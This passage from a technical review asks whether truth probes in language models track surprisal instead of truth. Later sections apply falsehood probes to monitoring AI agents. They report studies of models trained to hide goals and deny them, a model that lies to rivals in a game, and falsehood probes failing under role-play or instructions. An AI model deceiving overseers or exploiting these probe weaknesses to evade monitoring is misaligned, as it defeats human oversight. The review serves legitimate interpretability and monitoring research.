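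The largest fall in a model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, in OLMo-2-7B, and accuracy in another model rose by 6.12 points. The researchers also built the opposite training set, with probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones. This should have helped a probe that relied on probability, but it changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Some of the 3.19-point fall may therefore come from training on extreme sentences, regardless of whether the grammatical or ungrammatical ones were more probable. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded with ordinary training succeeded again.

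A fall of three points still matters, however, because the probes were not very accurate. In the five models with the strongest grammar signals, including OLMo-2-7B, successful probes averaged 67% accuracy on English. Three points would be almost a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

Sentence length could also have affected the selection. If Li and Kim ranked sentences by total probability, which falls with length, they would have tended to choose long grammatical sentences and short ungrammatical ones. The experiment would then have tested the probes against length as much as against surprise. Ranking by average surprisal per token, or by the surprisal of the critical word, would avoid this.

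### Overlap with truth and plausibility

A probe could ignore probability but still respond to unacceptable sentences in general, not only ungrammatical ones. So Li and Kim tested grammar probes on 26 datasets in which the sentences differ in something other than grammar. Six compare categories from *Shades of Zero*, such as improbable and impossible events. Nine divide sentences by human ratings, such as how easy they are to picture. The other eleven are truth datasets from Marks and Tegmark, including the statements about cities and Spanish words with and without "not".

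Averaged over models, 11.2% of the grammar probes succeeded on these datasets, and 11.5% of the probes trained on these datasets succeeded on grammar. The success rate from one grammar dataset to another was 55.9%. Most of the overlap came from a few of the 26 datasets.

Li and Kim pooled truth with the other contrasts in these rates, but the rates still set a limit. If every success of a grammar probe had been on a truth dataset, the rate for truth would be

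11.2% × 26 / 11 = 26.5%

The true figure is between zero and that upper limit, which is less than half the rate between grammar datasets. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 27.2% for truth probes tested on grammar.

These rates could understate the connection, because a probe that is consistently wrong counts as a failure. If a grammar probe responded partly to how well words fit together, it would tend to classify affirmative statements about cities correctly and negated ones wrongly. The negated dataset would then count as evidence of no overlap, even though the probe was responding to the same property in both datasets.

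Li and Kim also tested grammar probes on implausible sentences, both grammatical and ungrammatical, in which every verb clashes in meaning with a noun. A detector of general oddness would flag all of these sentences and could not separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Yet the probes' average accuracy was only 1.06 points lower than on plausible sentences, and the largest drop in any model was 4.34 points. On average, about 90% of the probes that had worked on plausible sentences also worked on the implausible ones.

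### Subtracting the shared direction

The remaining overlap raises the question of whether the grammar probes depend on it. Li and Kim removed it from each probe's direction θ. If φ is the difference in means for another contrast, such as true and false statements, the new direction is

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / |φ|²) · φ

The subtracted part is the projection of θ onto φ. For example, if θ is (4, 3) and φ is (2, 0), then θ·φ is 8 and |φ|² is 4, so the projection is 2φ, or (4, 0). Subtracting it from θ leaves (0, 3). This new probe is at right angles to φ, so moving an activation along φ does not change the probe's score.

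In one version of the test, φ was the average of the directions from all 26 datasets. Averaging can hide a shared signal because opposite directions cancel, so in another version φ was the single direction most similar to the grammar probe's. In both versions, the probes performed almost as well as before, and performance dropped most in the smaller models.

That result means little unless the subtraction can damage a probe. As a control, Li and Kim subtracted the average of 26 directions from other grammar datasets. The probes could then no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the method can remove a signal when φ contains it.

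The control is not perfectly matched. Directions for different grammatical errors have much in common, so their average preserves a strong shared signal, whereas the 26 other contrasts mix truth, plausibility and ratings. Each test also removes only one direction at a time. If a grammar probe overlapped with truth along one direction and with plausibility along another, removing one direction would leave the other overlap in place. Removing both at once would be a stricter test.

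### From grammar probes to truth probes

A direction in a model's activations can evidently represent a property of whole sentences without just reflecting their probability. This makes it more plausible that models have a separate direction for truth, but it doesn't show that any particular truth probe has found one.

A practical concern is that truth probes may also respond to grammatical errors. Researchers usually train these probes on grammatical statements, so the training does not determine how a probe will respond to an error. "The city of Paris are in France" is true, but a probe that shares part of its direction with grammaticality might give it a lower score than the grammatical version. A monitor with this fault could flag true statements by people writing in a second language. Researchers could measure how much a truth probe depends on this overlap by subtracting a grammar direction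 from it.

The training set built against probability can also be adapted, by taking true statements from the least probable group and false ones from the most probable. This is harder with truth than with grammar, because a false statement that a model rates as very probable may be one it has got wrong, and a true statement that it rates as very improbable may be a fact it never learned. A probe trained on such examples would have to fit labels that contradict the model's information. Statements like "The city of Paris is not in France" largely avoid this problem, because the ending is expected and a capable model will have learned where Paris is.

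## Contexts that make a false statement expected

A few words of context can also make a false statement expected, even if the model has learned the fact. After "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore the capital of Malta is", the obvious next word is "Brasília", although the capital is Valletta. A truth probe applied to the completed sentence could respond to how expected it is, whether it is true according to the text, or whether it is true in the world.

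Suppose the probe's truth score is

score = w·W + c·C − s·S

where W is 1 if the statement is true in the world, C is 1 if it is true according to the preceding text, and S is its surprisal. Here "Valletta" has W = 1 and C = 0, and "Brasília" has W = 0 and C = 1. The score for "Brasília" minus the score for "Valletta" is

c − w + s·(S_Valletta − S_Brasília)

If this is positive, truth in the text and the change in surprisal together have a larger effect than truth in the world. The result does not show which of the two was responsible, because the premise that makes "Brasília" true in the text also makes it expected. Separating them requires a text in which the expected word is false according to the text itself.

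### Stories and counterfactual sentences

Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) played listeners short Dutch stories that gave objects human feelings. In one, a peanut sings about a girl it has just met. After this story, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted", although real peanuts are often salted and never in love.

One explanation is that listeners build a mental model of the story's world and check new words against it. But surprisal alone may explain the effect. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023) used the original stories to test language models and word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), all learned only from text. Some reproduced the effect.

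A counterfactual premise can also make a false statement expected. *Marking the counterfactual* (Kulakova, Freunberger and Roehm, 2014) describes an experiment by Nieuwland with the sentence "If dogs had gills, Dobermans would breathe under water". The response to the critical word was comparable to that in a true sentence about fish with gills. Without the clause about dogs having gills, the critical word produced a large N400.

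This is weaker evidence that the N400 is insensitive to real-world truth than the peanut story is. Someone who says the sentence about Dobermans isn't claiming that they breathe under water. The whole sentence is arguably true, so a detector of real-world truth that processed all of it should classify it as true.

Readers also keep track of the facts behind a counterfactual. "If the racing driver had won the race" implies that the driver lost. In an eye-tracking study that Kulakova and colleagues describe, readers reread the text more often when a later sentence had the driver's team celebrating instead of commiserating. So the "if" clause made the false idea that the driver won acceptable in its own sentence, but not in a later one.

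Kulakova and colleagues looked for a response at the point where a sentence becomes counterfactual, which German marks with a single verb, "wären" instead of "waren" (both mean "were"). In 16 readers, the counterfactual form produced a more negative signal over the front of the head between 450 and 600 milliseconds. Surprise probably doesn't explain this, because other people had rated the counterfactual form as more natural in these sentences and used it in 13% of sentence completions, compared with under 1% for the other form. The researchers suggest that readers need extra effort to represent both the supposition and the facts. But they chose the time window by inspecting the recordings, so the finding needs replication.

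### Surprisal after a false premise

*Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) reports the following values for the last word of "The capital of Malta is ...".

| Preceding text | Last word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brasília | 18.1 |
| None | Valletta | 0.16 |
| The capital of Malta is Brasília. | Valletta | 2.5 |
| Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore | Valletta | 12.8 |

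If these are natural logarithms, the false premise alone reduced the probability of "Valletta" from 85% to 8%, and adding the words "since" and "therefore" reduced it to about three in a million. Most of the lost probability presumably went to "Brasília". A detector of surprise would therefore flag the true statement.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether surprisal reveals contradictions in general. They used four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and averaged surprisal over each conclusion's content words. With "since" and "therefore", the AUROC was at least 0.98 for facts about capitals, languages and software. It was 0.67 to 0.70 for descriptions of pictures, and 0.56 to 0.87 for simple statements about which room a person is in.

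The near-perfect results are weak evidence about the effect of the premise, because the contradictory conclusions were also false in the world. With a suitable threshold, surprisal identified most of them even without a premise. The researchers therefore swapped premises and conclusions, so that a true statement about a capital contradicted a false premise. Accuracy fell in every format, but least with "since" and "therefore". Surprisal evidently depends on both the text and what the model learned in training, and the wording of the premise affects how much each matters.

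Some of the errors show that a word can be expected even when it contradicts the text. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", one Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of any word. "Kitchen" also ranked third after the premise "John is not in the kitchen", even when the prompt included "since" and "therefore". Yet the model recognised the contradiction when the researchers asked it directly about the bedroom premise and the kitchen conclusion, so the surprisal of "kitchen" did not reflect what the model could work out from the text.

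Repetition may be one reason a false statement is expected. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" makes no sense because she had not eaten an apple before. Yet "apple" had lower surprisal than in a version that had mentioned only pears. Surprisal was lower still when Megan had eaten an apple before, so the models' expectations reflected both the events and the repeated word.

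People make a similar mistake. In eye-tracking experiments with these stories, a matching word earlier in the text made the incoherent continuation easier to read. If a truth probe measured surprise, it should likewise rate Megan's impossible second apple as less likely to be false when the story has already mentioned an apple, but the earlier mention should not have this effect on a probe that tracked truth in the text.

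### Truth directions after a premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how truth probes respond to premises in older Llama-2 and OLMo models. One set of prompts described a picture the model could not see. A prompt might label the description "Four children are playing in some water" correct, then label the statement "The children are wet" either correct or incorrect. A second set used school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a right or wrong answer as the conclusion.

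The next table shows the average probability that difference-in-means probes on Llama-2-7B assigned to the conclusion. The researchers trained these probes on examples with premises described as correct in the prompt.

| Data | Conclusion | Prompt calls the premise correct | Prompt calls the premise incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Supported by the premise | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | Contradicted by the premise | 0.16 | 0.49 |
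| Pictures | Supported by the premise | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Pictures | Contradicted by the premise | 0.16 | 0.23 |

In the science data, the supported conclusions were the right answers. When the prompt rejected the premises, the probe barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It had apparently learned whether an answer fits the text more than whether it is true. A small model may also not have known many of the answers.

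The picture data are harder to reconcile with the view that the probe tracks what is true in the text. If the prompt negates the statement that children are playing in water, there is little reason to think they are wet, but the probe still gave such conclusions an average probability of 0.79. Like the N400 to sentences about sparrows and vehicles, it seems to have responded mainly to whether the ideas were related.

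The model's probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" showed the same weakness. For supported conclusions about pictures, the probability of "correct" was 0.57 when the prompt accepted the premise and 0.58 when the prompt rejected it. So expectation could explain the pattern in the probe's scores. However, the probe identified which conclusions the premises supported with 92% accuracy, compared with 69% for the model's own answers. Some of that advantage may come from the probe's training on labelled examples.

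Irrelevant text also moved the probes. Schouten and colleagues compared its effect with that of a real premise:

distraction = |p(conclusion after irrelevant text) − p(conclusion alone)| / |p(conclusion after premise) − p(conclusion alone)|

If a real premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and a string of random characters changes it to 0.6 or 0.4, the distraction is 0.5. For the picture data, difference-in-means probes trained without premises had an average distraction of 0.99 for random characters and 1.10 for unrelated sentences. Training with premises reduced these to 0.53 and 0.73. These results show that a probe's score for a statement can depend heavily on text that has no bearing on its truth. Because the measure ignores the direction of each change, they don't show that irrelevant text makes everything look false, as might happen if the probe simply detected surprise.

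In the most informative experiment, researchers took science premises labelled correct in the prompt and, without changing the text, moved their activations in Llama-2-13B towards the "false" end of the truth direction. Conclusions that the premises supported then scored up to about ten percentage points lower on that direction, and conclusions that the premises contradicted scored higher.

A signal of general oddness doesn't easily explain these opposite effects, because making a premise look odd should have moved both kinds of conclusion the same way. The surprise account could still hold if the model treats odd premises as unreliable, but oddness would then play the same role in reasoning as falsehood. The effect was small, and even weaker for directions found by logistic regression.

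### Rotation of the truth vector

A fixed probe can also fail because context changes the direction along which true and false statements differ. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model to write a continuation that supported or refuted a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false continuation from the activation before the true one. If v is this difference without the passage and v′ is the difference with it, they calculated

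cos θ = (v·v′) / (|v| |v′|) and R = |v′|² / |v|²

Here θ is the angle by which the passage turns the vector, and R shows whether true and false move further apart. For example, if v is (2, 0) and v′ is (1, 2), then θ is 63 degrees and R is 1.25.

A probe that keeps using the old direction v retains a share of its original separation equal to

√R · cos θ

In the example this is 0.5, so the probe's scores for true and false statements would be only half as far apart, even though the total distance between them has grown. If θ exceeded 90 degrees, the probe would rate false statements as more true than true ones.

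In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles. They became more similar in the middle layers, then stayed at about the same angle or moved apart again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contradictory passages turned them 13 to 22 degrees further than several kinds of irrelevant text did. Contradictory passages also increased the separation slightly (R = 1.20, compared with 1.34 for passages that agreed with the model).

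The extra rotation does not identify what the vector represents. If true and false continuations differed only in surprise, and the model represented surprise along one fixed direction, context could lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector, but θ would always be 0 or 180 degrees. The same would hold for a single fixed truth direction. For each statement, one prompt instructed the model to support it and the other to refute it, so the vectors also contain the difference between these instructions. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent link between the geometric changes and changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

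### Conversations that reverse a truth signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found complete reversals. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after simple factual questions. Then they put a short conversation before the questions, in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. They measured

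margin = Σ [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

The margin was positive without the conversation and negative after it, so the probe now rated wrong answers as the factual ones. A surprise detector would do the same, since wrong answers are expected on opposite day. Instructions to lie create the same problem. Jayabahu (2026) points out more generally in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if a probe is trained only where the true answer and the prescribed answer agree, we cannot tell which one it detects.

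Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, with labels that followed the facts. The new probe had to classify the same answer as true whether or not it was expected. They tested it on two prewritten role-play conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

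Training the probe against one kind of expected falsehood thus did not protect it against another. The conversations made particular claims expected and also presented them as true, so either could have caused the reversal. Repeated words probably do not fully explain the reversal, because a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

A conversation in which two speakers argued about whether they were conscious is more revealing, because after a few turns the model's factuality readings swung back and forth with the sides of the argument. A change of speaker should not change what is true according to the text, but it does change what one expects to be said. It is also possible that the model represents each speaker's claims as true from that speaker's point of view.

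### Role-playing people with outdated beliefs

Charles Darwin would probably have agreed that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a theory physicists later abandoned. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used false beliefs like this one to test what a truth probe outputs when a model plays a historical character. They studied ten historical people and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

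The researchers trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements. They then told Llama 3.3 70B to play a character and gave it each test statement in the user's turn, so the probe measured how the model processed a claim rather than its own speech. They report that putting the statements in the model's turn did not significantly change the results.

Let Δ be the change in a statement's average truth score when the model takes on a character. The measure of interest was

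gap = Δ(falsehoods the character believed) − Δ(falsehoods the character rejected)

With instructions alone, the gap was 0.86 on the probe's raw scale, and it was positive for all 15 characters. When the model took on Darwin's role, his outdated beliefs looked truer relative to other falsehoods. A surprise account predicts this, because a text involving Darwin is more likely to mention the aether and to express belief in it.

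But the outdated beliefs did not score as true. In another version, the researchers trained the model on 300 answers in each character's voice. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for ordinary true ones. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the characters would also have accepted. Training had raised the score for the false beliefs by only 0.05.

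The model's behaviour was similar. After it asserted an outdated belief in character, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the character's era. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. The probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore contains information about what a character would believe that the truth probe largely doesn't capture.

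The truth probe's average scores support this. Falsehoods the characters believed averaged −1.10 and those they rejected averaged −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements. Old theories such as the aether have appeared in many books, so they are probably less surprising than falsehoods invented for an experiment. If the probe mainly measured surprise, the old theories should have scored noticeably higher, but their average was slightly lower.

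That argument depends on a guess about surprisal, which the study did not measure. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Their controls are also consistent with a general effect of context. When they replaced instructions with 32 biographical facts written in the first person, the gap was 0.88 for facts about the right character and 0.67 for a mixture of facts about other characters. Even ordinary encyclopedia facts produced a gap of about 0.33. These figures come from layer 30 of the Llama model, where the probe separated true from false statements no better than chance once they were in chat format. The 0.86 came from layer 56, where the probe's AUROC in that format was 0.92. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

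Fine-tuning a model can have a larger effect than giving it a role. The same study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmful medical advice, which is known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics. False statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible then moved 28% of the way from ordinary falsehood to ordinary truth.

### True in the text and true in the world

A truth signal can change with context without being faulty. "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until a picture or a text specifies which children. "Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story but false as a claim about a real boy, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats such fictional truths as a separate type in its probe data. Most truth probes are trained on isolated statements, with no surrounding text to contradict the facts, so their training does not determine whether they will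 track truth in the text or truth in the world when the two conflict.

Surprise can explain the peanut story, the reversal on opposite day and much of the effect of premises on truth probes. A signal tied only to facts about the world cannot explain any of these. Surprise less easily explains why supported and contradicted conclusions responded in opposite ways when researchers moved the premises' activations, or why outdated beliefs scored as false while the model was playing someone who held them. Neither result is decisive without surprisal measurements for the same statements in the same contexts.

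The sentences about John and Megan could provide a better test. After "John is not in the kitchen", the claim that he is in the kitchen is false in the text but fairly expected, and John is fictional, so no facts about a real person can affect the result. If a truth probe still classified the claim as false, it would be detecting more than surprise. The experiment would also need versions without "not", so that the probe could not succeed by labeling as false every statement that follows a negation.

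Whether a tool should judge a statement against its context or against the real world depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that checks a summary against its source should accept "the capital of Malta is Brasília" if that claim is in the source, but a tool meant to stop an AI system from repeating errors in documents should reject it.

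## Falsehood probes used to monitor AI models

A monitor for an AI agent has a narrower purpose than a fact-checker. It should flag statements that the model generates but internally represents as false. Today's most advanced monitors are mostly language models that review an agent's actions and, when available, the reasoning it writes before acting.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute judges that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning. Earlier that year, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight might change, from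 audits before a model's release to investigations after an incident.

Probes are attractive for monitoring because they don't need the model to write down its reasoning. But reading a model's internal activity has limits too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes tools at the AI company Anthropic that translate this activity into text. Anthropic already bases some monitors on these tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

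### Knowing falsehoods in the FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far to monitor AI models with falsehood probes. They trained the probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The families include ordinary chats, party games such as Werewolf, reports on the output of software tools, and questions about long passages from novels.

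The researchers avoided the question of what a model intends. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's last response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The transcript itself clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact when nobody gives it a reason to say otherwise.
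- The model could only have done well in training by learning the fact.

Under this definition, honest mistakes and true but misleading statements are not knowing falsehoods. A true statement can still count as one if the model wrongly believes it is false.

Nearly all of FIBS relies on the first kind of evidence. In one transcript, the user describes a desk lamp with a 150-watt bulb, and the assistant's summary gives 100 watts. When the user asks for the exact wattage, the assistant repeats the wrong figure. Anyone can label this example without knowing which model wrote it, so the same transcripts can train probes for many models. The researchers call such cases contextual falsehoods, and they call a falsehood introspective if labelling it requires knowledge of the particular model.

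About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The answer "Yes" is true only if the response was accurate. In 39,250 transcripts the follow-up answer is fixed text of this kind, so its words alone do not determine the label.

FIBS contains 81,508 transcripts with a falsehood and 81,508 without. Within each family, the researchers also removed transcripts until the two classes were similar in number of messages and length of the last response, but they did not balance the classes for surprisal. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

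### Why authorship is a form of surprise

Five of the families consist mainly of on-policy text, which FIBS records from models as they play games, face pressure to change an answer or continue in the voice of a disreputable character. If the false responses in a family were on-policy and the true ones came from elsewhere, a probe could learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether it is false. FIBS therefore adds off-policy transcripts to these families.

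Authorship leaves a trace because a model tends to write what it finds probable. Suppose that a model with next-token probabilities p reads text from a writer with probabilities q. The average surprisal per token is

H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q) measures how unpredictable the writer is and D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the writer's probabilities and the model's. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the average surprisal of its own answers is 0.33. If another writer says "No" 60% of the time, the average rises to 1.42, of which 0.75 comes from the divergence. A probe that responded to "the model did not write this" would largely be responding to that extra surprise.

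For most of the models Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, every transcript in FIBS is off-policy, so a probe cannot use authorship to separate the classes during training. Two of the probed models wrote 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts. But some off-policy text is much more surprising than the rest, and surprise may correlate with the labels because of how the researchers generated the answers.

To get a false follow-up answer, the researchers usually gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to make a false correction, and then deleted the instruction. They did the same to get honest corrections of earlier falsehoods. The model wrote without a hidden instruction only when it gave a true answer after a true response. In a family with equal numbers of the four combinations of true or false response and follow-up, and leaving aside fixed text, the model therefore wrote all of the false answers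 and half of the true ones under a hidden instruction. A detector that responded only to traces of the deleted instruction would have an AUROC of 0.75.

Answers written this way are probably less expected, because nothing left in the transcript explains them. In one example, the assistant correctly says that Bob Riley is a politician. When the user asks about Riley's main policies as governor of Alabama, the assistant retracts its answer and says that he focused on expanding alligator hunting. This claim is both false and bizarre. Adding off-policy text removes authorship as a cue, but it doesn't make true and false answers equally surprising.

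### The contrast score and the self-report baseline

When testing the probes, the researchers often add a follow-up question and write the answer themselves. They run the probe once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and call the difference between the two scores the contrast score.

A simple model shows what this subtraction removes. Suppose that the falsehood score of a transcript ending in answer a is

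f(a) = K + d·F(a) + b·S(a)

where K is the contribution of everything before the answer, F(a) is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true, and S(a) is the answer's surprisal. The contrast score is then

f(Yes) − f(No) = d·[F(Yes) − F(No)] + b·[S(Yes) − S(No)]

If the question is "Did you respond truthfully?", the first bracket is +1 after a lie and −1 after an honest response. K cancels, so an unfamiliar name or an odd topic earlier in the transcript should no longer affect the result. The cancellation is only approximate for the more complex probes in the study, which do not simply add such terms.

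The second bracket remains, and the study includes a baseline that measures it. The self-report baseline is the log probability of the answer that admits a lie minus that of the answer that denies it. Here it is

log P(No) − log P(Yes) = S(Yes) − S(No)

This baseline can work even when the model doesn't confess to lying. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and "No" 0.05 after honest responses, the baseline is −2.9. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 after lies, the model still denies lying, but the baseline rises to −1.4. A probe that does no better than this baseline may be measuring only how expected each answer is.

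On two benchmarks of AI agents that use software tools, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes also caught more dishonesty than the self-report baseline. The agents wrote both the honest and the dishonest steps themselves, so a difference in authorship cannot explain this result.

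### The same denial from two models

One test in the study uses models that the team or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such models deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it, so only its denial is a lie. The transcripts have the same structure once the models' written reasoning is removed, but a probe still distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the true denials.

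Where the words match, no detector that reads only the text could do this. But the models may assign different probabilities to the same denial, or to the same "Yes" to a follow-up question. The study's main text gives no self-report figure for this comparison.

Every lie in this test comes from one model and every true denial from the other, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting some other difference that training left between the models. The contrast score would remove such a difference if it were constant, but not if it affected "Yes" and "No" differently.

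The researchers do report the baseline for a related test within single models. Each of eight models denied its own goal and also goals it did not have. The table gives the AUROCs for self-report and for the study's most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

| Hidden goal | Probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 |
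| Steer users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Invent citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Overpraise one company's researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Present itself favourably | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assume the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assume the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Do badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The medians are almost equal, at 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report. The probe was clearly worse than self-report for the two models that assume the user's gender. These results show that the models carry information about which denials are lies, but not that the probe finds any information missing from the model's own answer probabilities.

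The model that promotes a cloud company allows a closer comparison, because it pursues that goal only when a line in its instructions identifies the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally with free-tier users, so the same denial is true when made to them. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Both sets of denials came from the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap.

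Even among free users, the probe tended to score denials about the cloud company higher than denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745, although both were true. Something about the subject apparently raised the score, perhaps surprise or a trace of the goal that the model has in the other setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

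The evidence that probes add something to self-report is stronger for politically sensitive questions that some models tend to answer falsely. For the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, all the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the researchers used a follow-up question. The AUROC for self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 family, but that range includes a smaller model on which the probes also did poorly. The models wrote both the false and the truthful answers themselves, so authorship again could not distinguish the two.

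However, this test leaves out the difficult cases. The researchers used only answers that another language model rated above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 scale of deceptiveness, which excluded 81 to 92% of each model's answers. In a separate test, they used a hint to make models change their answers to exam questions. The flexible probe and self-report were both almost perfect on the larger Qwen3.5 models, so that test cannot distinguish them.

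### Probes trained only where models are truthful

A probe can be perfectly accurate on honest text and still give the wrong result when a model lies. Jayabahu demonstrated this in September 2026 with a small game. The model's instructions state a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes every round.

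In rounds with an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those rounds could be detecting either. In rounds with a rival, one is always the opposite of the other, which means that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A version of Gemma 2 9B, rewarded in training for playing the game well, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on rounds with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rounds with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of round reached 1.000 using activations from the same layer, so the first probe's low score doesn't by itself show that the model had hidden the truth.

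The model made no mistakes in its answers to rivals here, so the prescribed answer was always the one it was about to give. That answer also had the lowest surprisal, so a probe trained on truthful contexts might be detecting the expected answer instead of the true one. Randomising the letters rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which the probe detects a particular letter, but the model could still represent "the value I will report" separately from the letter.

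The probes did not always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave every rival the same value regardless of the secret, the probes trained on ally rounds had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Identical training labels therefore don't always make a probe track the wrong property.

A probe's success on honest text, even in the condition being tested, doesn't show that it will work on deceptive text. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of the instructions to deceive rivals. For one version, he compared a probe newly trained on that version's ally rounds with a probe trained under different instructions. Both were 100% accurate in ally rounds, but in rival rounds the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

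The probes trained on both kinds of round had about twice as many training examples, so their improvement may not come only from separating the labels. They may also have detected a copy of the secret value, which appears in the instructions. Jayabahu tested this with a value that the model had to work out by comparing two quantities. In one version of Gemma 2 9B, a probe could not detect the inferred value up to layer 16 but detected it perfectly later, while a stated value was detectable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was not just detecting a copied token, although that model lied in only some of the rival rounds.

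FIBS avoids the basic problem because it contains both true and false responses, and the false ones include denials and corrections as well as simple errors. But most of its lies come from other models acting on deleted instructions. Jayabahu points out that examples of a model's own lies may not exist if nobody has caught it lying yet.

### Personas that state falsehoods

In the other critique from September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on three models told to act as 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They asked about 100 questions per character and also asked each model the same questions when it was acting as an ordinary assistant. A person checked the resulting 8,916 responses. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant,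 even if it fits the character.

The first test compares true answers from the assistant with false answers from the characters. Most of the earlier probes did reasonably well, but the instructions alone reveal which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's instructions. The true answer is then off-policy and less likely than the false one, which the model wrote in that role. In many of these pairs, a detector of surprise should rate the true answer as more likely to be false.

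Two further tests isolate possible causes of failure:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt shows several questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- In the compliance test, the model must follow a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

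The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B of six of the earlier probes, described by their training data, and a new probe from the study.

| Training data | Different instructions | Same character's instructions | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts without a chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
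| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
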